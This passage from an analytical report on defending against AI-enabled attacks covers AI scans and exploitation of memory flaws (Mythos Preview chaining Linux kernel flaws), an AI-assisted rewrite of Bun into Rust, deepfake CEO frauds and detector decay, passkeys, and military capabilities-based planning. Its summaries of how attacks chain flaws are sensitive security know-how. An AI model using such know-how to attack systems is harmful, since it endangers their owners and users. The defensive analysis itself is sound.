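Five-year-old code would have 4.5 times fewer flaws than new code, which is close to what Google reports. But 20-year-old code would have only 10 times fewer, rather than about 3,000 times fewer, and nearly all of the remaining flaws would be subtle ones that AI might now find. The 16-year-old FFmpeg flaw fits this description, since it survived years of intensive automated testing.

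The OpenBSD result is also somewhat reassuring. Anthropic ran Mythos Preview on the system about a thousand times, for under $20,000, and the most serious flaw it found would let an attacker crash a computer remotely but not take it over. Such crashes could still do a lot of damage to a company's network, and most old software has had much less attention than OpenBSD.

Google's choice to start with new code still seems right, because new code probably has more flaws and takes less work to make safe. The advice to leave old code alone is now weaker. Old code needs at least an AI scan, and somebody has to fix the flaws it finds. If programmers have stopped adding new memory flaws, each fix permanently reduces the total.

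### Rewriting half a million lines in 11 days

Google could also assume that rewriting old code would be slow and expensive, but AI may be changing that. Bun is a tool for running JavaScript programs, with over 22 million downloads a month. Its developers had written most of it in Zig, a language that, like C, leaves memory management to the programmer. They tested it heavily but kept finding memory errors. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025. In May 2026, Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 for much of the work of translating its 535,496 lines of Zig into Rust.

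Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, describes the process. He estimates that a small team of engineers would have needed a full year, during which they couldn't have improved or repaired the existing version. The AI took 11 days:

1. Sumner spent about three hours working out with Claude how to express Bun's Zig patterns in Rust, and Claude wrote the rules down as a guide.
2. Claude worked out how long each piece of stored data needed to last, which a Rust program has to make clear.
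3. Claude translated 3 files as a trial and then all 1,448, with up to 64 copies of the model working at once.
4. Two other copies reviewed each file. They saw only the changes, without the first copy's reasoning, and their instructions were to assume the code was wrong.
5. Claude fixed the compiler's errors and then worked through Bun's existing tests until they passed.

The last step was possible because the tests, which make about a million separate checks, were written in a third language and worked on both versions.

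The translation kept Bun's old design and therefore many of its old ways of handling memory. Bun's *Rust codebase audit* (2026), which AI generated about ten days after the translation, counted 13,365 unsafe blocks. It estimated that programmers could replace about 9,300 with safe code but would have to keep about 4,000. It also flagged functions that the new code presented as safe but that could still cause memory errors. *2026 W20* (kt3k, 2026), a digest of changes to open-source projects, reports that Bun's developers have fixed some errors of this kind. The translation did not improve the safety of Bun's C++ code, which made up about a fifth of its code beforehand, or of the large C and C++ libraries it relies on.

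Reports from users are good so far. In July, Willison (2026) found the Rust version of Bun running inside Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which probably put it on millions of devices before Bun had made it a regular release. Prisma, a company that hosts other people's programs, had memory leaks and lost connections with the old version, and says the Rust version handled the same situations perfectly. These reports are evidence about reliability, but nobody seems to have published a count of security flaws before and after the change, and Bun's own staff wrote the most detailed account of it.

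Bun was also a favourable case. It had an excellent set of tests, its creator supervised the work, and its owner makes the AI. A hospital that wanted to rewrite the software in an old scanner might have no tests and nobody who remembers how the code works. The compiler prevents most new memory errors in the rewritten code, but the translator may introduce logic errors or lose fixes that programmers made years ago, and only tests or careful review would reveal them.

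### Defences that block and defences that slow

Some defences protect software that still has flaws, even if nobody knows what the flaws are. For example, Android's memory manager surrounds some pieces of memory with forbidden zones, and a program that writes into one of them crashes at once. This made the one memory flaw that Google found in Android's Rust code useless for taking over a phone, and the crashes also helped Google find the flaw. The protection is on by default on Google's own phones and many others.

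Anthropic recommends several measures of this kind for company networks, including safer default settings, detailed activity logs, and multi-factor login, which requires something besides a password, such as a code from the user's phone. None of them depends on a particular patch arriving in time. Multi-factor login also stops an attacker from getting in with only a stolen password, which memory safety does not prevent.

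Carlini and colleagues distinguish between defences that block an attack and those that only make it tedious. They expect the second kind to become much weaker, because AI models can do tedious work quickly and cheaply. A simple calculation shows why. If a defence adds $h$ hours of skilled work to an attack, and each hour costs the attacker $w$, the attack becomes more expensive by

$$\text{added cost}=h\,w.$$

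A defence that adds 200 hours of work at $100 an hour costs the attacker $20,000, which is enough to discourage many criminals. If AI does the same work for a hundredth of the price, the same defence adds only $200 and is a much weaker deterrent. A defence that blocks the route completely remains just as effective, because the attacker can't get through by working longer.

The AI model Mythos Preview found many memory flaws in the Linux kernel, several of which an attacker could trigger from another computer. After several thousand scans, it had not managed to exploit any of those remotely, because Linux has several layers of protection. When it started with an ordinary user's account on the machine, the protections only slowed it down. In nearly a dozen cases, it gained full control by combining two, three or four flaws.

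Planners can't always tell which kind of defence they are choosing. Carlini and colleagues count the random placement of Linux's code in memory as a hard barrier, because an attacker who doesn't know where something is can't easily change it. But Mythos Preview got past this barrier by finding a second flaw that revealed the location, so the protection depended on how hard that second flaw was to find.

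Multi-factor login can also belong to either kind, depending on how it is designed. A six-digit code has a million possible values. If the system allows unlimited guesses, a computer will eventually find the right one, so the code only slows the attacker down. If the system locks the account after five guesses, the chance of success is 5 in a million, however fast the attacker's computer is. Even then, the attacker might persuade the user to read out the code over the phone. A physical key that works only with the genuine website would prevent that too.

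Defences that slow an attacker are still useful if somebody is monitoring for intrusions. If an intruder needs ten hours to get from the first computer to the valuable files, staff who notice within four hours have time to protect them. If AI cuts the ten hours to one, staff would have to notice within the hour, which few could do without AI tools to read the logs. Delay therefore keeps its value only if detection speeds up as much as the attack does, and a company that invests in delay or detection alone may gain very little.

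Removing flaws also makes the remaining barriers stronger. Suppose an attacker needs three separate flaws to get through a well-protected system and has an independent 50% chance of finding each one. The attack succeeds with probability $0.5^3$, or 12.5%. If safer code cuts the chance of finding each flaw fivefold, to 10%, the attack's probability of success falls 125-fold, to $0.1^3$, or 0.1%. The true gain would be smaller because real flaws aren't independent, but a planner who treats memory safety and layered protection as alternatives will undervalue both.

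Barriers matter most for equipment that nobody will soon rewrite or patch. In Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, Bruce Schneier and David Lie worry about factory controllers, medical devices and older banking systems. They expect AI models to find fewer flaws in such software without expert help, because the models have seen less of it in training. But an attacker who knows the field could supply that help. The equipment's owners often can't change its code, but they can connect it to a separate network that accepts messages only from the few computers that need to communicate with it. This closes most routes to its flaws without anyone having to find them.

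## Verifying identity or detecting fakes

A criminal who can imitate a company's chief executive can get an employee to make a payment without exploiting a flaw in the company's software. The threat-specific defence is to train software to recognise deepfakes, which are recordings that AI has made or altered. The threat-agnostic defence is to check that the request came from the chief executive, however convincing the recording is.

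Deepfake attacks are already common. The research firm Gartner found that 41% of corporate security chiefs had seen at least one deepfake deception on an employee's audio call in the past year, according to Help Net Security's *Trio accused of using deepfake CEOs and bogus lawyers to scam businesses* (2026). People are also poor at spotting fakes unaided. Cumhuriyet's *Yapay zekayla oluşturulmuş bir yüzü ayırt etmeyi öğrenebilir misiniz?* describes an experiment in which 45 adults tried to pick the AI-generated face out of three. Before training, they chose correctly 41% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from guessing.

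### Detectors go out of date

A detector learns from examples of fakes, so it may miss fakes made by newer programs. In *Performance Decay in Deepfake Detection*, Richings, Leblanc and colleagues (2025) measured how quickly detectors' performance declines, using two collections of real and fake webcam videos from August 2024 and April 2025. The test videos in the two collections showed different people, and different programs had made the fakes.

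| Detector trained on | Tested on | Fakes caught | Genuine videos wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older videos | Older videos | 98.7% | 2.7% |
| Older videos | Newer videos | 64.2% | 4.2% |
| Newer videos | Newer videos | 99.2% | 0.3% |
| Newer videos | Older videos | 97.8% | 24.2% |

The detector that caught nearly all the older fakes missed more than a third of the newer ones. Better fakes may not explain the whole decline, because the detector trained on newer videos wrongly flagged a quarter of the genuine older videos. The collections must therefore also differ in ways unrelated to fakery.

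Detectors do worse still on the fakes that people encounter. For *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that people had flagged as possible fakes in 2024. They scored detectors by AUC, the probability that a detector rates a random fake as more suspicious than a random genuine item (1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing). The best open-source video detector's AUC fell from 0.96 on its original test data to 0.63 on the new collection. The best commercial products correctly classified 78% of the videos, 82% of the images and 89% of the audio.

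This was a hard test because people often submitted recordings they couldn't judge themselves. But the audio figure is probably too high, since the researchers relied partly on commercial detectors to decide which clips were fake.

Regular retraining helps. In *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection*, Miyachi and Uys (2026) tested a detector that their company, BitMind, keeps updating with new fakes. Later versions raised AUC from 0.864 to 0.936 on videos from programs too new for the original version to have learned from. On the videos that Chandra and colleagues collected, the April 2026 version scored 0.82, slightly better than the best commercial product in the original test. But when Miyachi and Uys set it to flag only 1% of genuine videos, it caught just 24% of the fakes.

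Suppose a company holds 10,000 video calls a month and 10 of them are fake. At that setting, the detector would catch two or three fakes and interrupt about 100 genuine calls. Staff would soon learn to ignore it. As with BioWatch, most of its alarms would be false because real attacks are rare.

### The Arup transfer

In January 2024 the British engineering firm Arup lost HK$200 million ($25.6 million) to people who impersonated its chief financial officer (CFO). The fullest official account is in the Hong Kong government's *LCQ9*, a reply to a legislator that leaves the company unnamed. Together with press reports, it gives this sequence:

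1. In mid-January an employee in Arup's Hong Kong finance department received a message, apparently from the CFO in Britain, about a secret transaction.
2. He had doubts, but he joined a video conference and saw what looked like the CFO and several colleagues. His suspicions then faded, according to Chen and Hu (2024), in *Deep sham*.
3. The fraudsters had made the video beforehand from public recordings, so nobody on the call interacted with him. They gave their instructions and ended the meeting on a pretext.
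4. They sent further instructions through a messaging app. He made 15 transfers to five local bank accounts over about a week, the South China Morning Post reported.
5. He then contacted headquarters and discovered the fraud, according to Business Insider.

Arup said the fraudsters had not compromised any of its internal systems, so safer software would not have helped.

If the employee had contacted headquarters before the first transfer rather than afterwards, the company would have lost nothing. He could have phoned the CFO on a number from the company's own directory, and the real CFO would have told him there was no such transaction. This check would have worked however convincing the video was, because the fraudsters would have had no part in the call.

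A better fake can still convince an employee that the call is unnecessary, as seems to have happened here. The rule therefore has to apply to every large payment to a new account, whether or not anyone is suspicious.

Even a rule of calling back about only some transfers would have limited the damage, because the fraud needed 15 of them. If Arup had called back about a random one in five, the probability of all 15 escaping a call would have been $0.8^{15}$, or about 3.5%. On average, about four would have gone through before the first call, which would have cut the loss by roughly three-quarters if the transfers were of similar size.

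Requiring two people to approve each payment would have helped only if the second person checked independently, because a colleague who watched the same video could have made the same mistake.

Hong Kong's police also advise people to ask a caller to turn their head, and to look for distortions. That would probably have exposed Arup's fake meeting, because the meeting was a recording and couldn't respond. But this threat-specific defence will fail once criminals have live deepfakes that can turn their heads convincingly. Asking a question that only the real person could answer will stay effective for longer, because it works even against a perfect voice clone, unless the caller has found out the answer. An executive at Ferrari ended a call from someone using a clone of the chief executive's voice by asking such a question, according to CIOL's *AI Becomes A Weapon as Cyberattacks Jump 18%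 Globally In 2025*.

### Calling the wrong person

Criminals can fake the person who confirms a request as well as the person who makes it. In November 2026 US prosecutors unsealed an indictment of three men over a scheme that allegedly stole about $129 million. According to Biometric Update's *Deepfake CEOs, stolen lawyer identities fuel alleged $129M fraud*, the group found accounting staff who could approve large transfers and sent them confidentiality agreements to sign. A fake chief executive then referred each employee to a lawyer at an international firm, who confirmed the deal and gave the payment details. The lawyer was also fake but usually used a real lawyer's name, so an employee who looked it up would have found a genuine person.

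One of the accused had a script for the lawyer's calls, with lines to discourage victims from talking to colleagues, whom the group evidently saw as a threat. Colleagues did prevent a loss at a New York investment bank, where an employee authorised a transfer of about $2.85 million but the back office stopped it before the money left.

A fraud at the Italian private bank Fideuram shows that even calling a real colleague may not be enough. In February 2026 its chairman received a WhatsApp message that seemed to come from the chief executive of the parent company, Intesa Sanpaolo. A caller with the cloned voice of a prominent lawyer then confirmed the request, and the chairman told his finance department to send about €95 million abroad. Gulf News' *Fake executives, cloned voice* attributes this account to two people who spoke to Reuters. Around €36 million is still missing.

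If the finance department had phoned the chairman, he would have confirmed the payments because he believed they were legitimate. Someone needed to call Intesa's chief executive, who had supposedly made the original request. A call-back rule should therefore require staff to check with the person named as making the original request, using a number from the organisation's own records.

Some frauds give a detector nothing to examine. In July 2026 the CFO of an engineering company in Pune, India, received a Teams message from a profile with her chief executive's name and photo, and sent 5.6 million rupees. The next morning the fraudster used the same profile to ask for another 15 million, but she phoned the chief executive and discovered the fraud, according to The Indian Express' *‘Boss scam’* (2026). Phoning him before the first payment would have prevented that loss too.

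### Logins that a copied website can't steal

Criminals imitate websites as well as people. In a typical phishing attack, the victim types a password and a six-digit code into a copy of their bank's website, and the attacker quickly enters both on the real one. A login bound to a device, using either a physical security key or a passkey stored on a phone or computer, prevents this. *Passwords and FIDO2 Are Meant To Be Secret* (2025) explains the standard method, which goes roughly like this:

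1. When the user registers, their device creates a pair of cryptographic keys. The website stores the public key, and the private key stays with the user.
2. At each login, the website sends a new random message, called a challenge.
3. The browser tells the device which web address is asking.
4. The device signs the challenge with the private key for that address, and the website checks the signature against the public key.

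A copy of the bank's website has a different address, so the device has no key for it and can't produce a signature that the bank would accept. This works even if the copy looks identical, because the browser checks the address, not the page's appearance. The user never sees the private key, so they can't type it into a fake site. A stolen signature won't work for a later login, because each login uses a new challenge.

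The best-known field evidence comes from Google, which began requiring all its employees to use security keys in early 2017. The company told KrebsOnSecurity (2018) that by July 2018 nobody had successfully phished the work account of any of its more than 85,000 employees. That is impressive for such an attractive target, but it is Google's own claim and covers only about a year and a half. Without a figure for earlier takeovers, nobody can tell how many the keys prevented. Sophos News' *Google hasn’t suffered an employee phishing compromise in over a year* (2018) quotes Google as reporting "no reported or confirmed account takeovers", which does not rule out takeovers that nobody noticed.

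Berladskyy and Aßmuth (2026) also conclude, in *An Analysis of Attack Vectors Against FIDO2 Authentication*, that passkeys largely resist phishing, although they built two attacks that succeeded. One used a corrupted device that generated keys the attacker already knew, and the other altered the victim's browser so that it trusted a fake website. Both require tampering with the victim's equipment, which is much harder than copying a web page.

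The weak point of passkeys is often account recovery for people who have lost their device. If a website restores their access with only a password, an attacker can phish the password and ignore the passkey. Netcraft's *Phishing After Passkeys* warns that some services also let a user create a new passkey after logging in with only a password, so a thief with the password could add their own. Daffalla, Myers and colleagues say in *Maybe there's only one passkey?* that it is unclear whether people know how to manage their passkeys after someone breaks into their account.

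Requiring a device-bound login from the employee alone would not have stopped the Arup fraud, because he was a real employee using his own account. But a company could require its CFO to approve large payments inside the payment system with their own security key. A person on a video call could then request a payment but not authorise it.

### What a signature on a photo proves

Cameras and editing programs can use the same kind of cryptography to sign a record of where a photo or video came from. Anyone can check which key signed the file and whether somebody has changed it since. This can help a journalist when a politician dismisses their genuine footage as fake. A signature doesn't prove that the footage shows what it seems to show, since a camera will also sign a photo of a staged scene or of a deepfake on a screen.

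A missing signature proves much less. Suppose a share $p$ of the recordings that reach a newsroom are fake, a share $a$ of the genuine ones carry a signature, and none of the fakes do. The probability that an unsigned recording is fake is then

$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)(1-a)}.$$

If 10% of recordings are fake and 10% of genuine ones are signed, an unsigned recording has an 11% chance of being fake, so a newsroom learns almost nothing from the missing signature. If 99% of genuine recordings were signed, the chance would be 92%. Signatures can also be lost without any intent to deceive, for example when somebody takes a screenshot.

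Developers can embed watermarks in whatever their AI models generate. Richings and colleagues think watermarks would work only if nearly all developers adopted them, which they call unrealistic because criminals can train their own models or try to remove the marks.

An organisation can avoid this problem if it controls what it accepts. For example, an insurer could require customers to photograph damage with its own app, which signs each picture. It could then reject all other pictures without having to decide whether they were fake.

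### Where verification stops helping

Call-backs work only if the organisation already has a trusted number for the person, and a lender has none for a new customer. A Hong Kong gang used AI face-swapping and stolen identities to apply for online loans worth HK$200,000. To guard against this kind of fraud, a lender may still need a detector, or else have to ask applicants to come to a branch.

Insiders can also defeat a procedure. *Senior Personnel At Telecommunications Company Charged With Multimillion Dollar Fraud*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, describes charges against three former senior employees of Telekom Malaysia's American subsidiary, who were accused of taking more than $20 million. The case didn't involve AI. A rule that requires two approvals won't stop a theft that both approvers planned together. A company can make such collusion harder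 by choosing the second approver at random from a large group, or from another department.

A bank or an employer can protect a transaction by holding the payment until somebody has proved who they are. This helps much less if the victim wants to pay. By the end of May 2024, Hong Kong's police had identified 21 deepfake videos that impersonated officials or celebrities, including one that showed the city's leader promoting an investment. If a bank phoned a customer who believed that video, it would reach the right person, and the customer would confirm the transfer. To prevent the payment, the bank would have to question the investment itself, which takes more judgement than checking an identity.

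People can change their minds without anyone's approval, so opinions have no comparable choke point. Checking a speaker's identity can expose a fake recording of a candidate, though perhaps only after many voters have seen it. A political chatbot that tells people it is an AI isn't impersonating anyone, so it would pass every identity check and could still persuade voters of something false.

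## Capabilities-based and threat-based military planning

Military planners have argued for decades about whether to prepare for particular enemies or for a range of possible ones. In threat-based planning, they size forces against named adversaries or scenarios. In capabilities-based planning, they choose, within a limited budget, which abilities to build for use against many possible adversaries. The United States officially adopted capabilities-based planning in 2001, beginning what is probably the longest attempt to plan a large defence budget without naming an adversary. By 2018, the country had largely returned to planning around particular rivals.

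### One enemy to stand for all the others

In threat-based planning, officials name an adversary, write a scenario for a war against it, and work out what forces they would need to win. The Pentagon planned this way from 1961, mostly against the Soviet Union. Davis, an analyst at RAND, calls the Soviet Union a "bounding threat" in *Analytic Architecture for Capabilities-Based Planning, Mission-System Analysis, and Transformation* (2002), an enemy so demanding that forces able to fight it could cope with most others. Davis describes this as a trick. It worked because the Soviet Union was a challenge on land, at sea, in the air and in space.

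Planning against one enemy could work very well. In 1981 the US Army announced AirLand Battle, a doctrine it had designed to stop the Soviet army and its allies in central Europe. The US Army knew the terrain and had studied Soviet equipment, tactics and supply lines in detail. In a 2015 USNI News article, Colonel Michael Pietrucha says this work led directly to the force that fought the 1991 Gulf War.

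But that war was against Iraq, which nobody mentioned when possible threats were discussed at Dick Cheney's Senate confirmation hearing for defence secretary in March 1989, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Threats or Capabilities?* (2009). The article counts the Gulf War as a success for broad capabilities, because Cheney won it with weapons that an earlier secretary had started without knowing who the enemy would be. Supporters of both approaches therefore claim the victory, and the facts fit either account. The Army tailored its forces to one enemy and they also worked against another, much as a vaccine that the United States bought for smallpox later worked against mpox.

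A 1979 Pentagon study of the Persian Gulf, with Davis as lead author, had used an Iraqi invasion of Kuwait as its example. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, planners switched to defending Iran, and Iraq got little attention until Cheney revived the scenario. The study also led the Pentagon to buy fast transport ships and to store equipment on ships near the region. These were still useful when Iraq invaded in 1990, because their designers had intended them for use anywhere. Davis is describing his own work, but it is a good example of a capability that stayed useful after planners set aside the forecast that had justified it.

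After the Soviet Union collapsed, the Pentagon needed a new standard for sizing its forces. In its 1993 review, it chose the ability to defeat two regional enemies at nearly the same time, which planners assumed would be Iraq and North Korea. Their scenarios specified how much warning there would be, when each side would mobilise and attack, and which units the enemy would have. To be safe, they assumed both countries would have larger forces than seemed likely.

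Davis objects that giving the enemy more forces makes a scenario harder in some ways and easier in others. A country that assembles a very large army gives more warning. A war fought from well-stocked bases doesn't test whether a military could fight without them. The military could therefore pass a test that looked like the worst case and still lack something it needed.

### The reason for the change

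The Department of Defense's *Quadrennial Defense Review Report* (2001) argued that the United States could not know with confidence which country or group would threaten its interests decades later, but could anticipate how an enemy might fight, for example by using surprise or deception, or by keeping American forces away from a region. The report therefore called for planners to prepare for those methods, whoever might use them. The department had largely finished the review before the attacks of 11 September 2001, which seemed to confirm its warning about surprise.

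This argument resembles Snyder-Beattie's about pathogens, but it is weaker, because physics doesn't force an enemy to use surprise or long-range missiles. An enemy who sees what the defender has prepared for can fight differently.

The review also changed less than its language suggested. It still required forces that could defeat aggression in two overlapping conflicts, and it kept the military about the same size.

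### Davis's method, step by step

The 2001 review didn't explain how to plan without a main enemy. Davis had been working on that problem since the 1990s, and his method goes roughly like this:

1. List many plausible conflicts. Davis's list has 15, from a Chinese attack on Taiwan to an American attack on drug lords in Latin America.
2. Work out which difficult missions keep recurring, such as halting an invading army quickly or destroying mobile missile launchers. Planners can ignore missions that the forces will be able to do anyway.
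3. For each mission, vary the assumptions widely. These include the amount of warning, which allies help, each side's strategy, the size and quality of the forces, and the terrain.
4. Test each possible force across all these conditions, and find out where it succeeds, where it struggles and where it fails.
5. Compare the options across missions and choose among them within a budget.

The third step matters most. Davis thinks the Pentagon had become good at listing different wars, but still studied each one with a single set of assumptions. For example, if planners assume a week's warning for both a war in Korea and one in the Persian Gulf, they don't learn what would happen in either with an hour's warning.

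His main example is an army that invades a friendly country, which American aircraft have to stop within 100 km, roughly the depth of Kuwait. Suppose the army advances $V$ km a day and will stop once it has lost $Z$ armoured vehicles. Its air defences keep the aircraft away for the first $T$ days. After that, $N$ aircraft each destroy $k$ vehicles a day. If no reinforcements arrive, the army gets about

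$$V\left(T+\frac{Z}{kN}\right)$$

kilometres before it stops. This is simpler than the model Davis used, but it shows how the assumptions interact. The table starts from a favourable case, with a speed of 35 km a day, 1,000 vehicles to destroy, a one-day delay, and 100 aircraft that each destroy 8 vehicles a day. All the values come from the ranges he tested.

| Case | Distance the army advances |
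|---|---|
| Favourable case | 79 km |
| The army moves twice as fast | 158 km |
| The aircraft must destroy three times as many vehicles | 166 km |
| Air defences hold out for five days | 219 km |
| Air defences hold out for five days, but there are twice as many aircraft | 197 km |

The force meets the goal in the favourable case and misses it in all the others. If the delay is five days, no number of aircraft is enough, because the army covers 175 km before any of them can attack. A planner who varied the assumptions would see that the money should go on shortening the delay or slowing the army down. A planner who studied only the favourable case might conclude that the force was adequate, or buy more aircraft for extra safety.

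### The budget is part of the definition

Davis's definition of capabilities-based planning requires planners to work within "an economic framework that necessitates choice". This rules out preparing for anything, which is how people often describe the method. Without a budget, planners would have no reason to reject any capability that might be useful somewhere.

He illustrates the choice with a scorecard that uses invented numbers. Each option gets scores for its value in two classes of war, its effect on managing the forces, and how well it reassures allies and deters enemies. In his example, a package of small precision bombs and an extra squadron of F-22 stealth fighters each raise the overall score from 5.0 to 6.2. The bombs cost $50 million and the fighters $600 million, so a planner would buy the bombs first.

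The scorecard's rankings depend on how much weight planners give each heading, and Davis doesn't claim there is a rigorous way to choose the weights. He suggests trying different weights and looking for options that rank highly under most of them. He also warns against deciding how much to buy by multiplying the probability of each war by its consequences. Some wars may be unlikely only because the United States is ready to fight them, so cutting the forces needed for such a war because its probability is low could make it more likely.

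### What happened after 2001

Parts of the armed forces had planned this way for decades without using the name. Planners of air and sea transport set goals for how much cargo the military should be able to move in a day, and how far, because the ships and aircraft would go wherever there was a crisis. They used scenarios to decide how much transport was enough, but didn't design it for one particular war.

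Combat forces were harder to plan for. The 2001 review called for a military that could win one of its two wars decisively, which could include replacing the enemy's government and occupying its territory. *Defense Planning in a Time of Conflict* (Larson, Eaton and colleagues, 2018), a RAND study for the Army, found that the review's planners don't seem to have fully worked out how many troops this would take. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003, and in January 2004 the defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, approved an emergency increase of 30,000 soldiers. The Army had an interest in the study's conclusion, but the increase is a matter of record. The planners had listed the right mission without testing whether the force could carry it out, which is the step Davis considered essential.

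The long wars in Iraq and Afghanistan turned many people against capabilities-based planning. Supporters of the ground forces complained that the Pentagon was buying advanced weapons, above all the F-22, for imaginary future wars while soldiers in the current ones lacked what they needed. The columnist Ralph Peters compared this to buying flood insurance while the house is on fire. By 2009 the defence secretary, Robert Gates, was planning mostly around current dangers. He intended to add about 20,000 soldiers, while the Air Force limited its fighter purchases and bought more drones. The Pentagon also went back to using scenarios about specific countries to decide what forces it needed.

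Air & Space Forces Magazine warned that this would leave the country open to surprise and recommended mixing both methods. The magazine was not neutral, because its publisher exists to support the Air Force, which was losing fighters under Gates's plan.

Whatever the Pentagon called its method, it went on measuring its forces by counting wars. Hoffman (2025), in *The Next National Defense Strategy*, lists the standard that each review set:

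| Year | What the forces had to be able to do |
|---|---|
| 1993 | Defeat two regional enemies at nearly the same time |
| 1997 | Defeat large-scale aggression in two regions, and handle smaller crises |
| 2001 | Defeat two enemies swiftly, one of them decisively |
| 2006 | Win two conventional wars, or one conventional war and one against irregular forces |
| 2010 | Win two large land campaigns, or one large air and naval campaign and a second conflict |
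| 2014 | Defeat one regional enemy and deny a second its aims, or make it pay too high a price |
| 2018 | Defeat one great power while deterring enemies elsewhere |

The 2018 National Defense Strategy completed the return to named rivals by making competition with China and Russia its main concern. A war against either would be much larger than one against Iraq, so the strategy dropped the goal of winning two wars at once and put more money into new technology, accepting a higher risk that a second enemy would take advantage of the first war. The 2022 strategy kept most of this and named China more explicitly as the rival to measure American forces against.

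In *Capabilities for Joint Analysis in the Department of Defense* (2016), Davis was still urging the Pentagon to use simpler models and more wargames with human players. He had asked for both in 2002, because planners can't vary many assumptions in a model that is too detailed to run often. The Pentagon seems to have adopted the name of capabilities-based planning much more fully than the method, so its record is better evidence about planning for breadth without testing it than about Davis's proposal.

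### The case against planning without an enemy

Critics say that capabilities-based planning provides no benchmark for how much capability is enough. Without a named enemy that the force must be able to defeat, planners can always find a use for more. James Mattis, then a Marine general, suggested that the Pentagon might also have lost public support because it had stopped connecting its purchases to a threat that people recognised.

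A related complaint is that a vague goal lets officials justify programmes they already want. Sharon Burke, an assistant secretary of defence, summarised the method as not knowing who the enemy was any more but wanting "really big weapons programs, anyway". The temptation is real, but naming threats doesn't remove it, because a planner who wants to protect a programme can choose a scenario that needs it. In 1997 a commission set up by Congress suspected that the two-war standard had become a way to justify the forces the military already had.

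Pietrucha makes a more basic objection: an enemy is more than a collection of weapons, and planners who ignore its geography, culture and aims will buy the wrong things. A short-range stealth fighter could be excellent in Europe, where many airfields are close to the front. It would be much less useful in a war with China, because the distances are huge and the only suitable base is Okinawa, which Chinese missiles could destroy. In that war, he says, range and payload matter far more than stealth.

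The example shows why planners should study particular places, but it doesn't count against Davis's version of the method. Davis varies the terrain, the available bases and the enemy's strategy, so his tests should reveal if a fighter works in Europe but fails in the Pacific. Pietrucha also lists enemies that capabilities-based planning failed to deter, including al-Qaeda and Russia in Ukraine. This is weaker evidence, because nobody knows whether planning against each one specifically would have deterred it.

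Davis calls the contrast a "red herring" because both methods study threats. No country would spend nearly $400 billion a year, the US defence budget at the time, on insurance against an abstract possibility. He objects to relying on one or two detailed scenarios. The National Academies' *Naval Analytical Capabilities* (2005) came to the same view. *Bad Idea*, a 2017 article from CSIS, a Washington research institute, calls the debate "largely false". It points out that nobody now wants to study only two threats, and that the methods differ mainly in how many threats they consider.

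That seems right about how planners should analyse a problem, but it doesn't settle how they should spend money. CSIS recognises this when it asks how to divide investment between known gaps and needs that may appear later. Two planners could examine the same hundred scenarios and still disagree about whether to prepare very well for the most likely one or fairly well for most of them.

### Hoffman's list of missions

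Frank Hoffman, a retired Pentagon official, wanted the next strategy, which was due by early 2026, to stop counting wars and rank missions instead. He puts them in this order:

1. Defend the homeland.
2. Deter aggression in Asia, with allies.
3. Modernise the nuclear deterrent.
4. Conduct unconventional warfare, including counterterrorism and help for partners' forces.
5. Deter aggression in Europe, with allies.
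6. Make space systems more secure.

The list combines the two older methods. The missions in Asia and Europe are mainly about China and Russia, while the other four don't depend on a particular enemy. Hoffman thinks counting wars overseas leads planners to neglect duties such as protecting ports and power grids at home.

Some critics of the recent strategies want forces that can fight two great powers at once. Hoffman's main argument against this is that setting the goal won't make Congress pay for it. He thinks the likely result is a larger force with perhaps 70% of the people and 70% of the modern equipment it needs, which would be unprepared for either war.

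He keeps Europe on the list partly as a hedge. A military designed only to defend Taiwan would consist largely of ships, aircraft and missiles, and could lack the tanks and anti-tank weapons that a land war needs. Planning for a second, very different war makes the force more adaptable, even if that war never comes.

A ranked list of missions still doesn't determine how many resources each should get. Hoffman would leave that to the defence secretary's judgement about risk, and Davis's method also ends with that judgement.

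### Lessons for defence against AI-enabled attack

Hoffman, Davis and their critics wrote about armed forces, and none of them applied this history to civil defence against AI-enabled attack. Any lesson for civil defence is an inference from their work and depends on how similar the two problems are.

The Iraq war suggests that a broad defence needs specific tests. A government could buy respirators to "protect critical workers from any airborne pathogen" without testing whether those workers could do their jobs in them. That would repeat the mistake of listing regime change as a mission without working out how many soldiers it would need. Auditors would have trouble spotting the omission, because the goal includes no measure of success.

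Davis suggests setting standards without specifying an enemy, such as the number of cities that rescue and decontamination teams could support at once. Snyder-Beattie's 24-hour target for respirators is a civil example, and the number of days a hospital can treat patients without its computer network could be another. Planners could then run an exercise to test whether a defence meets the standard.

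The tests should also differ from each other, for the same reason that Hoffman keeps Europe on his list. If planners choose the most frightening pathogen as a bounding threat and assume that a defence against it will handle the rest, their plan could fail against an infection that spreads silently. A disease that kills quickly also gets noticed quickly, just as a large army gives more warning.

Planners who do have a named rival have good reason to tailor their defences to it. Hoffman describes how Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state hacking group, got into American ports, water utilities and telephone networks, apparently so that it could disrupt them in a crisis. A water company can study how the group works and search its own network for signs of it. This is the civil equivalent of the Army studying Soviet tactics, and it could be well worth the money even if it does nothing against other attackers.

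Many civil defences have no such opponent. A bank may face thousands of criminals who share only access to similar AI tools, so learning one gang's habits would reveal little about the next. Military planners have fewer serious enemies to consider, because few countries can build a large army and doing so takes years. If AI gives more people the skill to attack, civil defenders will face a wider range of attackers and have less reason to plan around any one of them.

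A wrong forecast may also do more harm in civil defence than it did in the Cold War. Tanks and aircraft that the United States built for Europe could fight in the Iraqi desert once their crews learned new tactics, but an anthrax vaccine can't be adapted to work against influenza. Tailoring medical stockpiles to specific threats is therefore probably riskier than one would infer from the military record. That record may be a better guide for teams of people, such as software engineers, who can move from fixing one flaw to fixing another.

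Mattis's point about public support probably applies here too, which creates a problem for anyone who wants to fund broad defences. Voters may pay more readily for protection against a disease they have heard of than against an unknown one. The same problem arose with Davis's Persian Gulf study. Its supporters used specific, believable wars to illustrate the need for general-purpose ships, and officials then focused too much on those wars. A government that used bird flu to justify a stockpile of respirators could get the money, but it would have to ensure that nobody later replaced them with a bird flu vaccine because the vaccine met the stated purpose better.

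## The record of all-hazards emergency management

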